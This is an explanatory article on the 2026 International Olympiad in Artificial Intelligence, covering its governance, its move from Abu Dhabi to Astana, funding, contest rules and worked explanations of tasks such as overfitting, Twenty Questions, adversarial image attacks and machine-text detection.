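# Kazakhstan as host of the 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence

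## The olympiad and its Kazakh host

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) is a yearly contest in which secondary school students build and train AI models. Its third edition was due to take place in Abu Dhabi from 2 to 8 August 2026. In March, with a war under way in the Gulf, IOAI (2026) announced that the event would move to Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, and keep the same dates. Safin reported in *Singapore to Host International AI Olympiad in 2027* that at the closing ceremony in Astana, Kazakhstan's representatives handed the IOAI flag to the delegation from Singapore, the host for July 2027.

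The IOAI is one of the international science olympiads, yearly contests for school students, each in a single subject. The best known are the International Mathematical Olympiad and the International Olympiad in Informatics, which is about programming. Each country generally runs a competition at home, picks a small team (four to six students in most subjects, according to IOAI's *About*) and sends it to the host city for several days of very hard problems. The students travel as national teams but mostly compete alone, and the medals go to individuals.

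Five people started the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), among them Elena Marinova, who now chairs its board. The legal body behind it is the LERAI Foundation, a non-profit registered in Bulgaria since December 2023. The first edition took place in Burgas, Bulgaria, in August 2024, with 41 teams from 32 countries and territories, according to the regulations that IOAI (2025) issued a year later. Kazakhstan took part. A secondary school, Beijing National Day School, hosted the second in Beijing in August 2025, as IOAI notes alongside that year's published tasks. The International AI Olympiad (IAIO) is a separate contest with a similar name. It drew 98 students from 24 countries to Ljubljana in February 2026, according to IRCAI's *IAIO 2026 Successfully Concluded* (2026).

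### Who runs the IOAI

The General Assembly is formally the highest authority, but the International Board does most of the governing. Each accredited country has one vote in the assembly, each board member has two, and each member of the LERAI Foundation has three. The assembly approves the regulations and elects part of the board.

The Board has up to eleven members. The assembly elects three, the foundation appoints three, one comes from the scientific committee, and four represent host countries. Under the 2025 regulations, the Board chooses the host, so the move to Astana did not need a vote of the participating countries.

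The four host seats belong to the previous host, the current one and the next two, so the IOAI evidently hopes to know its hosts about two years ahead. The host's organising committee pays for beds, meals, local transport, venues, medals and computing power, and receives up to 80 per cent of the participation fees. Teams pay for their own flights.

Singapore had an easier start than Kazakhstan. NTU Singapore says the announcement came at the August closing ceremony, but IOAI (2026) had already given the Singapore dates, 4 to 10 July 2027, at a community meeting on 20 May. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) and AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, will organise the event together. IOAI's *2027 Singapore* presents the organisers' case for the city, citing the government's AI strategy, its investment in research and talent, and the fact that over half the world's population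 lives within a six-hour flight. The page is mainly promotional and does little to explain how the Board decided.

The problems come from the International Scientific Committee, which writes the syllabus, collects and tests problems, and supplies most of the jury. IOAI's *International Board* lists Ali Sharifi of Sharif University of Technology as the committee's chair in the spring of 2026. The jury usually has five members, who answer students' questions about the wording of the problems during the olympiad, score the work, hear appeals and draw up the ranking. The Board must approve the committee's main decisions, including the contest rules.

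### How students get there

Before a country can enter the main contest, the Board must accredit an organisation there. That organisation must run a selection open to students across the country, and nobody may make a profit from it. The Board can withdraw accreditation, for instance if the country misses two editions in a row.

The number of accredited countries and territories rose from 124 in March 2026 to 131 by the end of June, or 68 per cent of the UN's 193 member states (IOAI, 2026). That percentage is slightly too high, since the IOAI also admits territories, such as Hong Kong and Macau, that are not UN members. Accreditation only gives permission to take part, and a little over a hundred countries and territories did so in Astana.

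Each country designs its own selection, but the IOAI asks that it be free or nearly free for students and that it not discriminate. Kazakhstan held its first national AI olympiad in 2025, and El.kz reported that the twelve strongest students went on to training camps, from which the team for Beijing would be chosen. The next year's selection began with an online round. The federation then invited 40 students to Astana for two days of practical problems, according to DKNews.kz's *500 Young AI Talents from 103 Countries Gather in Astana* (2026). According to AI Singapore's *International Olympiad in AI*, Singapore's students go through a preliminary round and a final assessment, then train with staff from NTU.

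A team has up to four contestants. The Board decides each year whether countries may bring a second team, and it allowed this for 2026. Contestants can be no older than 20 on 1 July of the contest year and must still have been at school the previous December.

An adult team leader goes with the students to look after them. The leader also normally casts the country's vote in the General Assembly, and translates the problems into the students' language shortly before each round. Because the leaders see the problems first, the organisers keep them away from phones and laptops while they work. In Astana they began translating at five in the morning for a round that started at nine, according to the schedule in IOAI's *Republic of Kazakhstan*.

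Countries with little history in science olympiads can enter one team without accreditation through the Global AI Talent Empowerment programme (GAITE). Their students compete at the same time as everyone else but on easier material. Under the 2025 rules, the first day's problems were similar to those of the main contest, the second day's were simpler, and students could ask for hints on both days. GAITE students have their own scoreboard and receive awards instead of medals.

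A country can stay in GAITE for at most five years and cannot return after moving up to the main contest. It is less clear who may join, because the regulations limit GAITE to countries that have never taken part in the IOAI, while the IOAI website describes it as open to any country or territory that wants to join. Countries can register through regional hubs in Rwanda, Brazil and Serbia, or through one that China and Japan run jointly.

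### What the students do

In a typical problem at the contest, the student gets a set of data and has to produce a model that makes good predictions about data the student has not seen. The contest is not about writing good prompts for a chatbot.

Suppose the task is to tell from a photograph whether a leaf is diseased. The student gets 800 photographs labelled with the correct answers, called the **training data**. The student chooses a type of model, which is in effect a long formula with many adjustable numbers, and runs a procedure that gradually changes those numbers until the formula's outputs mostly match the answers. The organisers hold another 200 photographs, called the **test data**, and keep the answers secret. The student's model labels these photographs, and the organisers compare its labels with the correct ones using a **score metric**, a rule for scoring a set of predictions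 with one number. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of predictions that are right.

The extra 200 photographs are needed because a model can match every training photograph and still be nearly useless. If it has enough adjustable numbers, training can make it work like a lookup table for those 800 pictures. Or, if most of the diseased leaves were lying on a grey table, the model may respond to the table. This is **overfitting**, a close fit to the training data that does not carry over to new data. An overfitted model might get 100 per cent of the training photographs right and 60 per cent of the test photographs. A simpler model that gets 90 per cent and 85 per cent is much better, even though it looks worse on the data the student can see. The opposite fault is underfitting, where the algorithm is too simple to pick up the patterns in the data, as Mucci explains in *Overfitting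 vs. underfitting*.

A more careful student can still go wrong by training fifty models, scoring them all on the test data and keeping the best. Some of that model's lead is luck, so it will probably do worse on the next batch of photographs. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh therefore recommend using a third set, the validation data, to choose between models and keeping the test data out of every decision.

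The IOAI takes the same precaution in its contest. Under the rules for Beijing (IOAI, 2025), students could see their scores on a validation set during the round, but their results came from a test set whose scores they learned only afterwards. A student who kept adjusting a model to raise its live score could therefore end up with a lower final score.

The organisers then convert the metric into points. In 2025 a submission that only matched the baseline, a simple solution that usually came with the problem, got zero. A submission that reached the maximum got 100. The maximum was either the best score by any contestant or 90 per cent of the score of the committee's own solution, whichever was higher. Say the baseline for the leaf problem is 60 per cent, the best contestant reaches 90 and the committee's solution reaches 95. Ninety per cent of 95 is 85.5, so the contestant's 90 sets the maximum.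 The plainer model, with 85 per cent on the test data, then earns

(85 − 60) / (90 − 60) × 100 = 83.3 points.

The overfitted model scores zero, even though it gets every training photograph right. Under the formula, a student's points can also depend on how the other contestants do. If another student finds a better model and raises the maximum, everyone below loses a little.

An informatics olympiad instead tests whether students can devise an algorithm, a procedure for solving a problem, and write it as a program. A problem might ask for the shortest route through a network of roads. The judges run the program on a set of test cases with limits on time and memory, as in IOI 2026's *Contest Rules*. Students can earn partial credit. Each of the six problems at the 2025 informatics olympiad had between two and twelve subtasks with their own points, according to *Scaling Test-Time Compute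 to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025). But a problem like the shortest-route one has a right answer in every case, and a good student can often prove that the program will always find it.

IOAI contestants also write code, usually in Python, but they don't write the rule that separates a sick leaf from a healthy one. The model learns that rule from the data during training, and nobody can prove that it will work on the next leaf. Contestants need to be good at choosing the model, preparing the data, and judging whether a good score is meaningful.

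The leaf problem is simpler than the olympiad's actual problems. IOAI's (2025) syllabus for 2026 runs from basic statistics-style methods to neural networks, image recognition, language models and audio. One 2024 problem, according to GitHub's *awesome ioai tasks*, was to adapt a language model to enciphered text in an unknown language. In Astana, the students had six problems over two days. Teams also competed in a robotics contest, and AI systems attempted the students' individual problems in a separate contest.

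### The federation and Bagdat Mussin

The main host in Astana was the Competitive Programming Federation of Kazakhstan (CPFED), a public association that trains young programmers and runs contests for them. Its name is translated in several ways, and Astana Hub (2026), a local partner of the olympiad, calls it the "Federation of Sport Programming". Competitive programming means solving algorithm problems against the clock, so the federation's main field is closer to the informatics olympiad than to the IOAI. It did have experience with AI contests, though. Danabek Kaliazhdarov, its general secretary, spoke of the 2026 national selection as the federation's own work and told DKNews.kz that such competitions had "evolved into a sport of their own".

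In the March announcement, Marinova also credited the federation with recently hosting the international chemistry and biology olympiads and the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university students. Astana did host both the biology olympiad and the ICPC finals in 2024. The chemistry olympiad looks like a mistake, since its 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions took place in Zurich, Riyadh and Dubai.

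Bagdat Mussin, who heads the federation, was Kazakhstan's minister of digital development, innovation and aerospace industry from October 2020 to May 2024. His successor, Zhaslan Madiyev, attended the olympiad's opening ceremony as deputy prime minister and minister of artificial intelligence, along with two other ministers and the head of the presidential administration. So although the federation is formally a public association, it probably had much better access to the state than most programming clubs do. In DKNews.kz's *IOAI 2026*, Mussin said that the organisers had prepared the olympiad in just four months, and that this was possible "thanks to the support of the Head of State" and the joint work of those involved.

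## The move from Abu Dhabi to Astana: the letter, the contract and the reasons

Kazakhstan took over as host from Abu Dhabi. On 18 December 2024, IOAI (2024) announced that the third olympiad would take place in Abu Dhabi, with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) as the main host. MBZUAI, a university devoted entirely to AI, was also the olympiad's "global gold sponsor", one rank below Google. It had more than nineteen months to prepare.

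Plans for Abu Dhabi were well advanced by the following winter. MBZUAI's *Inside the 2025 International Olympiad of AI* (2025) already presented the city as the next host after Beijing, and the IOAI opened registration on 28 November (IOAI, 2025). National committees had been able to register for sixteen weeks when the plan changed.

The organisers' case for the city began with safety. IOAI's *2026 United Arab Emirates* described Abu Dhabi as "the world's safest city, for the 8th year in a row". Rankings of this kind usually measure crime, not the risk of attacks like the strikes that hit the Emirates in March 2026.

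### The letter and the contract

Marinova announced the move in a letter dated 21 March, which IOAI published on its website. She called it a precaution and cited "recent developments in the Middle East" without mentioning the war directly. She wrote that everyone hoped the situation would soon stabilise. Nobody could know in March what the Gulf would be like in August, and committees that send teenagers abroad can't easily wait until July to find out.

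According to Marinova, the IOAI and MBZUAI decided jointly to leave Abu Dhabi after consulting unnamed "international advisors". The regulations let the Board choose the host, so it probably didn't need the university's agreement. Still, a joint decision was a gentler way to take the event from a major sponsor, and Marinova thanked MBZUAI at some length. It is unclear which of the two first suggested leaving, or whether MBZUAI had any say in choosing Astana. Marinova wrote only that the choice of Astana followed "intensive discussions of the available options".

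The plural suggests that other cities were considered, but she named none. She thanked countries that had offered support, raised concerns or shared information about "their national policies and guidance". The offers of support may have included offers to host. The reference to national policies probably means that some committees had told the IOAI what their governments thought of sending students to the Emirates. If so, the olympiad risked losing teams even if Abu Dhabi was calm in August.

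IOAI tells prospective hosts that they normally submit an expression of interest, which the Board reviews, and that shortlisted applicants then go through further discussions and paperwork. In March the organisers had at most about three weeks between the strikes and the letter, so they must have shortened this procedure a great deal.

The contract became public slightly later than the choice of city. On 21 March, Marinova wrote that the IOAI was still working with Kazakhstan on the next steps, though the federation had already begun its preparations. About two days later, the state news agency Qazinform reported that Mussin had announced a signed contract.

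Neither side seems to have published the contract. Its main terms probably follow the regulations, which already settle what a host pays for and how much of the fees it receives. But replacing a host also meant deciding things that don't come up in an ordinary year, such as whether MBZUAI would get anything back for the work it had done and what would happen to any fees that countries had already paid.

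### Why Astana

Marinova gave five reasons for the choice: Astana was safe and easy to reach, the federation was experienced and ready, the government supported it, and the olympiad could keep its dates. DKNews.kz later listed them in the same order. The Times of Central Asia's *Astana Hosts Largest International AI Olympiad to Date* (2026) gave four of them and attributed them to the IOAI. The press coverage therefore mostly repeats the letter and is not independent evidence of why Astana won.

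On safety, Marinova relied on the travel advice of two governments. She wrote that the US State Department had Kazakhstan at Level 1, "exercise normal precautions", the lowest of its four levels, and that the British Foreign Office treated travel there as safe with standard precautions. The second description is a bit stronger than the Foreign Office's usual language, since its advice pages warn that no travel can be guaranteed safe. Her basic point still seems right, since Astana is about 3,300 kilometres from Abu Dhabi and Kazakhstan was not a party to the war.

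Safety explains very well why the olympiad left Abu Dhabi, but it does little to explain the choice of Astana, because the same reason applies to many other places. The State Department has long had dozens of countries at Level 1, including Japan and Singapore.

In peacetime, Abu Dhabi would have been much easier to reach than Astana. The organisers had advertised it as within eight hours' flight of 80 per cent of the world. IOAI gave no such figure for Astana and mentioned only direct connections across Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Russia has closed its airspace to European Union airlines since 2022, so their flights to Astana have to pass south of Russia. Most teams from Africa and Latin America had to change planes, and for some the obvious place to do so was the Gulf.

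Marinova said the visa procedure was online, quick and simple "for most nationalities". Citizens of the EU, the United States, Britain and several dozen other countries don't need a visa for visits of up to 30 days. But with 124 accredited countries and territories, the olympiad must have had a good number whose citizens did need one. More than a hundred countries and territories sent teams, so visas can't have been a general obstacle, though they may have caused trouble for particular teams. A team that stayed at home may just as well have lacked the money for flights.

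The federation's experience is the easiest of the reasons to check, and it holds up only in part. Marinova credited the federation with three events, but the chemistry olympiad seems to have been included by mistake, and it is not obvious what a programming federation would have contributed to the biology olympiad.

The best evidence is the ICPC World Finals of September 2024. El.kz's *Kazakhstan to host 2024 ICPC World Finals* reported 142 university teams in the finals. At three members per team, that makes 426 contestants, close to the size of the Astana olympiad, which has about 120 teams of up to four. Both events also need a very large hall, a reliable network, and software that scores hundreds of people's work as they submit it. The main difference is that training AI models takes far more computing power than running short programs.

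Mussin was also Kazakhstan's digital minister until May 2024. Most of the preparation for the ICPC finals presumably took place while he was in office, so their success may be due as much to the state as to the federation.

The federation had also run a smaller AI contest before. According to Astana Hub, the federation and DSML.KZ, a community of data specialists, organised AI Olymp, the country's first national AI olympiad for schools. The digital ministry supported that contest too.

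Government support was promised in March and was clearly visible by August. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev opened the olympiad, which according to the newspaper *Kazakhstanskaya Pravda* (2026) took place under his patronage and that of UNESCO. The robotics final was at Alem.ai, the state-backed AI centre in Astana. The government also had its own reasons for wanting the event, since it has made AI a national priority.

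Competitive programming, the federation's field, had already joined Kazakhstan's official list of priority sports, according to El.kz's *Sports programming to become priority sport in Kazakhstan*. That may have made it easier to get the Kazakh National University of Sports as the main venue, although the organisers have not said so.

Kazakhstan had also stepped in for a Gulf host only weeks earlier. In February 2026 it signed an agreement to host the 2029 Asian Winter Games, as reported in Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan signs host country agreement for 2029 Winter Asian Games* (2026). The Olympic Council of Asia had originally given those Games to Saudi Arabia. Kazakhstan's National Olympic Committee, not the programming federation, handled that change, which came before the March strikes and left three years to prepare. Still, it suggests that the country was unusually willing to take on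 events that other hosts could no longer hold.

The organisers kept to the dates Marinova had announced. Teams arrived on 2 August, sat the two individual rounds on 4 and 6 August and left on 8 August, the same week that the IOAI had set for Abu Dhabi.

Other organisers postponed their events in the Gulf. Token2049, a cryptocurrency conference due in Dubai in 2026, was put off until 2027. Postponement costs a conference money, but most people who have booked can come a year later. School students often can't, because the IOAI's rules require contestants to have still been at school in the December before the contest. A student who finished school in the summer of 2026 could have competed that August but, unless the Board changed the rule, not in 2027. A year's delay would also have clashed with the 2027 olympiad.

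A shorter delay would also have been awkward, because most contestants would have been back at school by September. University contests have more freedom over their dates. The ICPC had scheduled its 2026 finals for 15 to 20 November, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC*, so it had over three months longer to see how the war developed.

Marinova did not rank her five reasons, so any weighting is guesswork, but a willing host organisation and government backing probably did the most to bring the olympiad to Astana. Many cities were safe and easy to reach, including Burgas and Beijing, which had hosted the olympiad before. It must have been much harder to find an organisation that would take several hundred guests at four months' notice, with a government ready to back it. A rival bid with equally strong backing would weaken this conclusion,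 but none has become public.

### 134 days

The teams arrived on 2 August, 134 days after Marinova's letter. MBZUAI would have had 592 days from the announcement of its award, more than four times as long. The 134 days roughly match the four months that Mussin mentioned to DKNews.kz, though the actual preparation time may have been slightly longer, since the federation was already at work when the letter came out.

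This is very little time to prepare an international event, but the federation did not have to start from nothing. The IOAI's scientific committee writes the problems wherever the olympiad takes place, countries were already choosing their teams, and registration stayed open through the change of host. The federation mostly had to provide accommodation, meals, a venue, transport, computing power and volunteers.

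IOAI's published programme for Astana suggests how the federation kept this manageable. Nearly everything took place at the University of Sports, including the practice session, both individual rounds, the first stage of the robotics contest and the closing ceremony. The students ate in its café and played football on its pitch. Apart from trips to Alem.ai, they had to leave the campus for little more than the opening ceremony at the Congress Center and an afternoon at Comic Con, a pop-culture festival in the Barys Arena, which was much less work to arrange than an evening of entertainment.

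Mussin's account of the preparations is naturally favourable, as he was describing his own federation's work. He thanked the government, the partners, the jury and the volunteers, but did not discuss what had gone wrong or what the organisers had left out for lack of time. The programme's fixed events took place, which is decent evidence that four months were enough but much weaker evidence that the teams noticed no difference.

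### Who paid

The teams paid part of the cost. According to IOAI's *Registration 2026*, the fee for four contestants and a leader covered airport transfers, six nights in double rooms, full board, the contests and the social programme. If 120 full teams came, the host had to provide them with 3,600 person-nights of bed and board, before counting observers and the jury. IOAI's *Financial Aid 2026* offered selected countries help with travel, a waived fee or both, for one team and its leader. Waived fees helped poorer countries to come, but somebody else had to cover those teams' costs.

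Some of that money came from companies. The general partner was Kaspi.kz, a Kazakh technology company best known for its payments and shopping app. The newspaper *Vremya* (2026) reported that Kaspi.kz also works with the federation and helps prepare the national team for international contests. The article reads rather like publicity for the company and includes a passage on its new AI assistant, but there is no particular reason to doubt the company's link to the federation.

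DKNews.kz names four other local partners: Freedom Holding Corp., a financial group; Astana Hub, the technology park; and the software companies Documentolog and Higgsfield AI. Freedom Holding was also familiar with the field, as its chief executive, Timur Turlov, had spoken in support of programming contests when the state made them a priority sport. Being able to turn to companies it already knew must have helped the federation, given how little time it had.

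The global partners included Google, the trading firms IMC, Jane Street and HRT, the computing provider DeepInfra, and Galbot, whose robots the students used in the team final. DKNews.kz called Huawei a "Local Platinum sponsor" at the start of the olympiad but listed it among the global partners at the end. This may just be a slip, but the difference could matter for the accounts, since a local sponsor presumably supports one host and a global one supports the IOAI itself.

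This information isn't enough to work out a budget. The lists of partners give no amounts, and some partners may have given equipment or services instead of cash. There is also no figure for the state's share, although Mussin considered its support essential. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, promised the winners cash prizes of more than 100,000 dollars in total, according to Forbes.kz's *Павел Дуров наградит денежными призами победителей олимпиады по ИИ в Астане* (2026). That money went to students, so it doesn't show what the week cost to run.

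MBZUAI remained a global partner throughout. On 31 July, two days before the teams arrived in Astana, IOAI (2026) introduced the university to them in a series on the olympiad's sponsors. The text advertised MBZUAI's bachelor's degree in AI and did not mention that the university had been due to host them. MBZUAI wants to recruit talented school-leavers, so the contestants were probably a large part of the olympiad's appeal, and the university could still reach them in Kazakhstan.

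## The rules and tasks of the Astana contest

Students began the contest at home in July, a month before the teams flew to Astana, with three practice problems that did not count towards their results. The Times of Central Asia reported that they had a month for these, but IOAI's *Community Meeting* (2026), a set of slides for team leaders, gave the dates as 1 to 15 July. IOAI's *Call For Tasks*, which invites problems for the 2027 olympiad, also describes a month at home, so the newspaper may have reported the usual schedule rather than that summer's.

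The practice problems carried no points, but the first individual round in Astana built on them. Only the second individual round consisted entirely of new problems. A student whose coach had gone through the practice problems thoroughly therefore had a head start on half the contest.

The at-home round was also a rehearsal for the organisers. IOAI wanted teams to get used to the contest software before they travelled, and team leaders had until 17 July to complain about the translations, the platform or the results. The scientific committee planned to meet on 20 July, which left it thirteen days to fix problems before the teams arrived.

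| Date (2026) | Event | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 July | At-home round, three unscored problems | All contestants |
| From 10 July | Preparation for the Team Challenge at home | All teams |
| 3 August, 7:00–9:00 | Practice round | All contestants |
| 3 August, 15:00–20:00 | Team Challenge in simulation | All teams |
| 4 August, 9:00–15:00 | First individual round | All contestants |
| 4–6 August | Practice on physical robots | Top ten teams |
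| 6 August, 9:00–15:00 | Second individual round | All contestants |
| 7 August, 9:00–12:00 | Team Challenge final | Top ten teams |
| 7 August, 16:00–18:00 | Closing and awards ceremony | Everyone |

### Fifteen questions for 1,400 animals

One of the at-home problems was an AI version of the game Twenty Questions. The student's program had to identify a hidden animal out of about 1,400, using at most 15 yes-or-no questions.

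The best question splits the remaining animals evenly, so that either answer rules out half of them. Ten such questions can single out one animal from at most 1,024, and eleven can do so from up to 2,048. A perfect player would therefore need eleven questions for the 1,400 animals and have four to spare.

Real questions are rarely that good. Suppose that three of the 1,400 animals have a trunk, and the program's first question is whether the animal has one. A yes would leave only three animals, but the answer will almost certainly be no, which leaves 1,397.

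Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in an answer that halves the possibilities. An answer that leaves a quarter of them gives two bits, and in general an answer that leaves a fraction p gives log₂(1/p) bits. A yes to the trunk question gives almost 9 bits and a no about 0.003. Because a yes is so rare, the question gives only 0.02 bits on average.

To find one animal among 1,400, the program needs log₂(1,400), or about 10.45 bits. Spread over 15 questions, that is 0.70 bits each. If a share p of the remaining animals would get a yes, the average information in the answer is

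H(p) = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

An even split gives exactly 1 bit. A 19-to-81 split gives 0.70 bits, so it seems a program could manage with questions that split fairly unevenly.

It would fail very often. With a 19/81 split, a yes gives 2.4 bits and a no only 0.3. If the hidden animal gets a no every time, the program ends up with 1,400 × 0.81¹⁵, or about 59 animals, and has to guess. An animal needs at least three yeses to end up alone, and about 44 per cent of the animals would get fewer. Other animals get a run of early yeses, and the program identifies them after five questions. These quick successes raise the average but don't help the program identify the animals that get mostly noes.

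To be sure of identifying every animal, a program has to plan for the worse answer to each question instead of the average. If q is the largest share of the remaining animals that any answer can leave, 1,400 × q¹⁵ must be no more than 1, so q can be at most about 0.617. Each question can therefore split the remaining animals no more unevenly than about 38 to 62.

A simple strategy is therefore to ask the question that comes closest to an even split. Decision trees, a standard method on the olympiad's syllabus, choose their questions in much the same way. Knowing the answers is harder. A program that deletes animals after each answer will delete the otter and never recover if its table lists otters as not living in water but the judge answers that they do. A stronger program gives each animal a probability, lowers it when an answer doesn't fit, and uses the spare questions to check doubtful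 cases.

### Six hours in the hall

On 3 August, the first full day in Astana, the students had to attend a two-hour practice round at seven in the morning, and some of them had landed only the day before. The round let them test their computers and logins in the main hall of the University of Sports, where they would sit the real rounds. After the opening ceremony, they came back for five hours of the Team Challenge, which ended at eight in the evening.

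The individual rounds on 4 and 6 August each had three problems and ran from nine until three. IOAI's published programme lists lunch on those days only for team leaders and observers, so the contestants presumably ate at their desks.

The team leaders got up before 5 a.m. and had three hours to translate three problems. The organisers then kept them in quarantine until 9:30 a.m. The contestants had been in the hall for at least 45 minutes by then, so leaders who had seen the problems could no longer tip them off. The leaders also ate in a separate café. A leader could still put a hint in the translation itself, and a jury would find it hard to notice in a language that none of its members reads.

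Translation matters more at the IOAI than in a mathematics contest, where a problem statement is often a few lines long. An IOAI problem has to describe the data, the answer format, the metric and any limits on the method, and a student who misunderstands one of these can lose hours.

After each round, students and leaders could appeal the results. They had 28 hours for the first round, from three in the afternoon on 4 August until seven the next evening. For the second round, the programme allowed only six hours before the final appeals session began at nine in the evening, because the jury had to settle the medals before the closing ceremony the following afternoon.

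The jury also met the contestants and leaders for an hour on the evening of each round to go over the problems. The first-round meeting came well before the deadline for appeals, so students could hear the jury's explanation before deciding whether to appeal.

### What the students could use

Contestants worked in Python, mostly in Jupyter notebooks, which let a programmer write and run a few lines of code, see the result, and continue below it on the same page. This suits machine learning, where much of the work is experimenting.

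Computing power is a bigger problem for fairness, because a student with a faster machine can train more models in six hours. According to IOAI's 2025 rules, all contestants in Beijing therefore had identical graphics processors (the chips that do most of the calculation in AI) with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. They used the processors through Bohrium, an online platform that also showed the problems and the scores.

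IOAI changed how much help from AI it allowed contestants during 2025. In May, IOAI's *Second version of the Contest Rules is here* (2025) promised them access to ChatGPT 4o to improve their code and find bugs. By August, the rules instead offered GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker model, with at most 4,000 tokens per query, or roughly 3,000 English words. They banned all other chatbots and coding assistants and limited internet access to a list of approved websites.

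The committee wanted tighter rules for 2026. When Abu Dhabi was still the host, MBZUAI described a plan for "zero internet access except for an AI assistant". Astana may not have followed that plan exactly. IOAI's June slides had separate headings for language models and allowed websites, which suggests that students could still open at least a few sites. They probably had an assistant too, though the language model heading alone doesn't prove it.

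MBZUAI said these limits were meant to keep the contest about ideas and careful experiments, and to guard against the temptation to "just ask the LLM", meaning a large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. This was a serious concern by August 2026, because the strongest public models could write, run and correct this kind of code with very little help. A student with unrestricted access to one would mainly have shown how well the model worked. The IOAI gave the same problems to AI systems that week in a separate contest, under rules set out in IOAI (2026).

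### Points and medals

Medals depended on a student's combined score in the two individual rounds. The Team Challenge had no influence on them.

If Astana kept the formula from Beijing, each problem was worth up to 100 points and the six together up to 600. The committee's own score, which can set the maximum, matters when a problem turns out to be too hard. Take a problem with a baseline of 60 per cent and a committee solution of 95, and suppose that the best contestant reaches only 70. The maximum is then 85.5, or 90 per cent of the committee's score, and this contestant earns

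(70 − 60) / (85.5 − 60) × 100 = 39 points.

The same contestant would earn 100 if the formula left out the committee's score, and small differences on a problem that nobody really solved could then decide medals. Because the formula includes that score, everyone scores low on such a problem, and the other five problems decide most of the ranking.

According to the encyclopedia article *International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence*, about half of the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of 1:2:3, or about 8, 17 and 25 per cent of contestants. In a field of 480, close to the number in Astana, 40 would win gold, 80 silver and 120 bronze. The top three also receive trophies. Other science olympiads award medals in nearly the same shares, so universities already know how to judge a student's rank among that year's contestants from an IOAI medal.

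A student who misses a medal but finishes in the top half on one of the two days gets an honorary mention. Awards for GAITE students have similar cut-offs. In June 2026 IOAI described the GAITE contest as the main competition plus hints. That sounds closer to the main contest than the 2025 version, in which GAITE students had simpler problems on the second day.

### What the students had to know

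The 2026 syllabus sorts topics by what a student should be able to do with them. Some topics require only practical skill. The syllabus gives the example of Adam, a common procedure for adjusting a model's numbers during training. Contestants should know when to use it but don't have to understand its inner workings. Other topics, such as backpropagation, also require theory. Backpropagation is the method that works out how each number in a neural network affects the error.

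The syllabus that IOAI published in October 2025 clearly emphasizes practice. More than half of its 60 entries require only practical skill, and nearly all the others require both practical skill and theory. Only one, underfitting and overfitting, is listed as theory alone, which is a little odd because contestants have to deal with it in nearly every problem.

Topics not on the list are excluded, but a problem can still involve something the list doesn't mention if students can do it by combining listed methods. At least two of the Astana problems seem to have worked this way.

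### The problems of the individual rounds

AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026), a press release from the industry group that helped train Russia's winning team, briefly describes all six problems. On the first day, students worked with audio, controlled robots in a virtual environment and searched for words by meaning. On the second, they attacked an image-recognition model, built a detector for text written by language models and generated versions of the olympiad's logo.

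The robot problem evidently developed from one of the at-home problems, in which a model had to guide a delivery robot to a package and then to the right destination while avoiding obstacles. The model receives the robot's situation, such as its position and what is nearby, and outputs the next move. A natural metric would be the share of deliveries the robot completes.

Engineers often train robots by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things out and gets a reward when they work. The syllabus doesn't list this method, although IOAI's June slides included it among the topics on which teams could ask for help. Students can also solve such a problem with methods the syllabus covers. If they have records of a robot that already drives well, they can train a model with each situation as an example and the robot's next move as the correct answer, much as they would train one to label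 photographs of leaves.

Even rare mistakes add up. If a delivery takes 100 moves and a single wrong one ruins it, a model that chooses the right move 99 per cent of the time will complete only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of its deliveries. A wrong move may also take the robot to a place that never came up in the records, where the model has not learned what to do. A solution that also trains on examples of getting back on course, or combines the model with an ordinary program that plans a route, is stronger than one that only copies the good runs.

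On the second day, the students had to fool an image-recognition model with an adversarial attack, a change to the input that a person would hardly notice but that makes the model give a wrong answer. In the usual form of the problem, the student gets a trained model and a set of pictures and returns altered copies in which no pixel has changed by more than a set amount. The score is the share of copies that the model gets wrong.

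A very simple model shows why this is possible. Suppose that it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. The picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Now the student changes every pixel by 0.01, far too little to see. If the student makes the pixels with positive weights darker and the others brighter, all the changes push the total in the same direction, and it falls by

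10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.

A picture with a total of 0.8 no longer counts as a cat. If the student had made changes of the same size in random directions, most would have cancelled out, and the total would typically have moved by about 0.01, a hundredth as far as the attack moved it.

Real image models are much more complicated, but a student can still use backpropagation to find which way to push each pixel. The same method is used in training to change the model's numbers so that the error falls, but in an attack the student keeps the model fixed and changes the picture so that the error rises. The syllabus doesn't mention adversarial attacks, but a contestant who understands backpropagation well can work one out during the contest. Someone who has only learned to call a software library's training function will probably try random noise. Partial solutions fall in between, such as one large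 push in the right direction, which usually works less well than many small ones.

Detecting machine-written text looks like a more familiar problem. A student would normally get passages labelled "human" or "machine", train a model on them and then label new passages. But if most of the machine-written passages happen to be about travel, the model may learn to recognise travel writing instead, just as the leaf model learned to recognise the grey table. A better approach is to measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since such models tend to choose likely words. Better still, the student can hold back all the passages on some topics and check whether the detector works on them.

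The choice of metric also makes a large difference. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 passages are by machines. A detector that always answers "human" has an accuracy of 90 per cent and is useless. Another detector flags 120 passages, of which 80 really are by machines. It gets 940 of the 1,000 right, so its accuracy is 94 per cent, which seems barely better. The F1 score, another metric on the syllabus, shows the difference much more clearly. It combines precision, the share of flagged passages that really are by machines (80 of 120, or 67 per cent), with recall, the share of machine passages that the detector finds (80 of 100):

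F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73.

A detector that finds no machine-written passages gets an F1 of zero. A student who reads the metric carefully will adjust the detector to suit it. If F1 decides the score, for example, flagging more doubtful passages may help.

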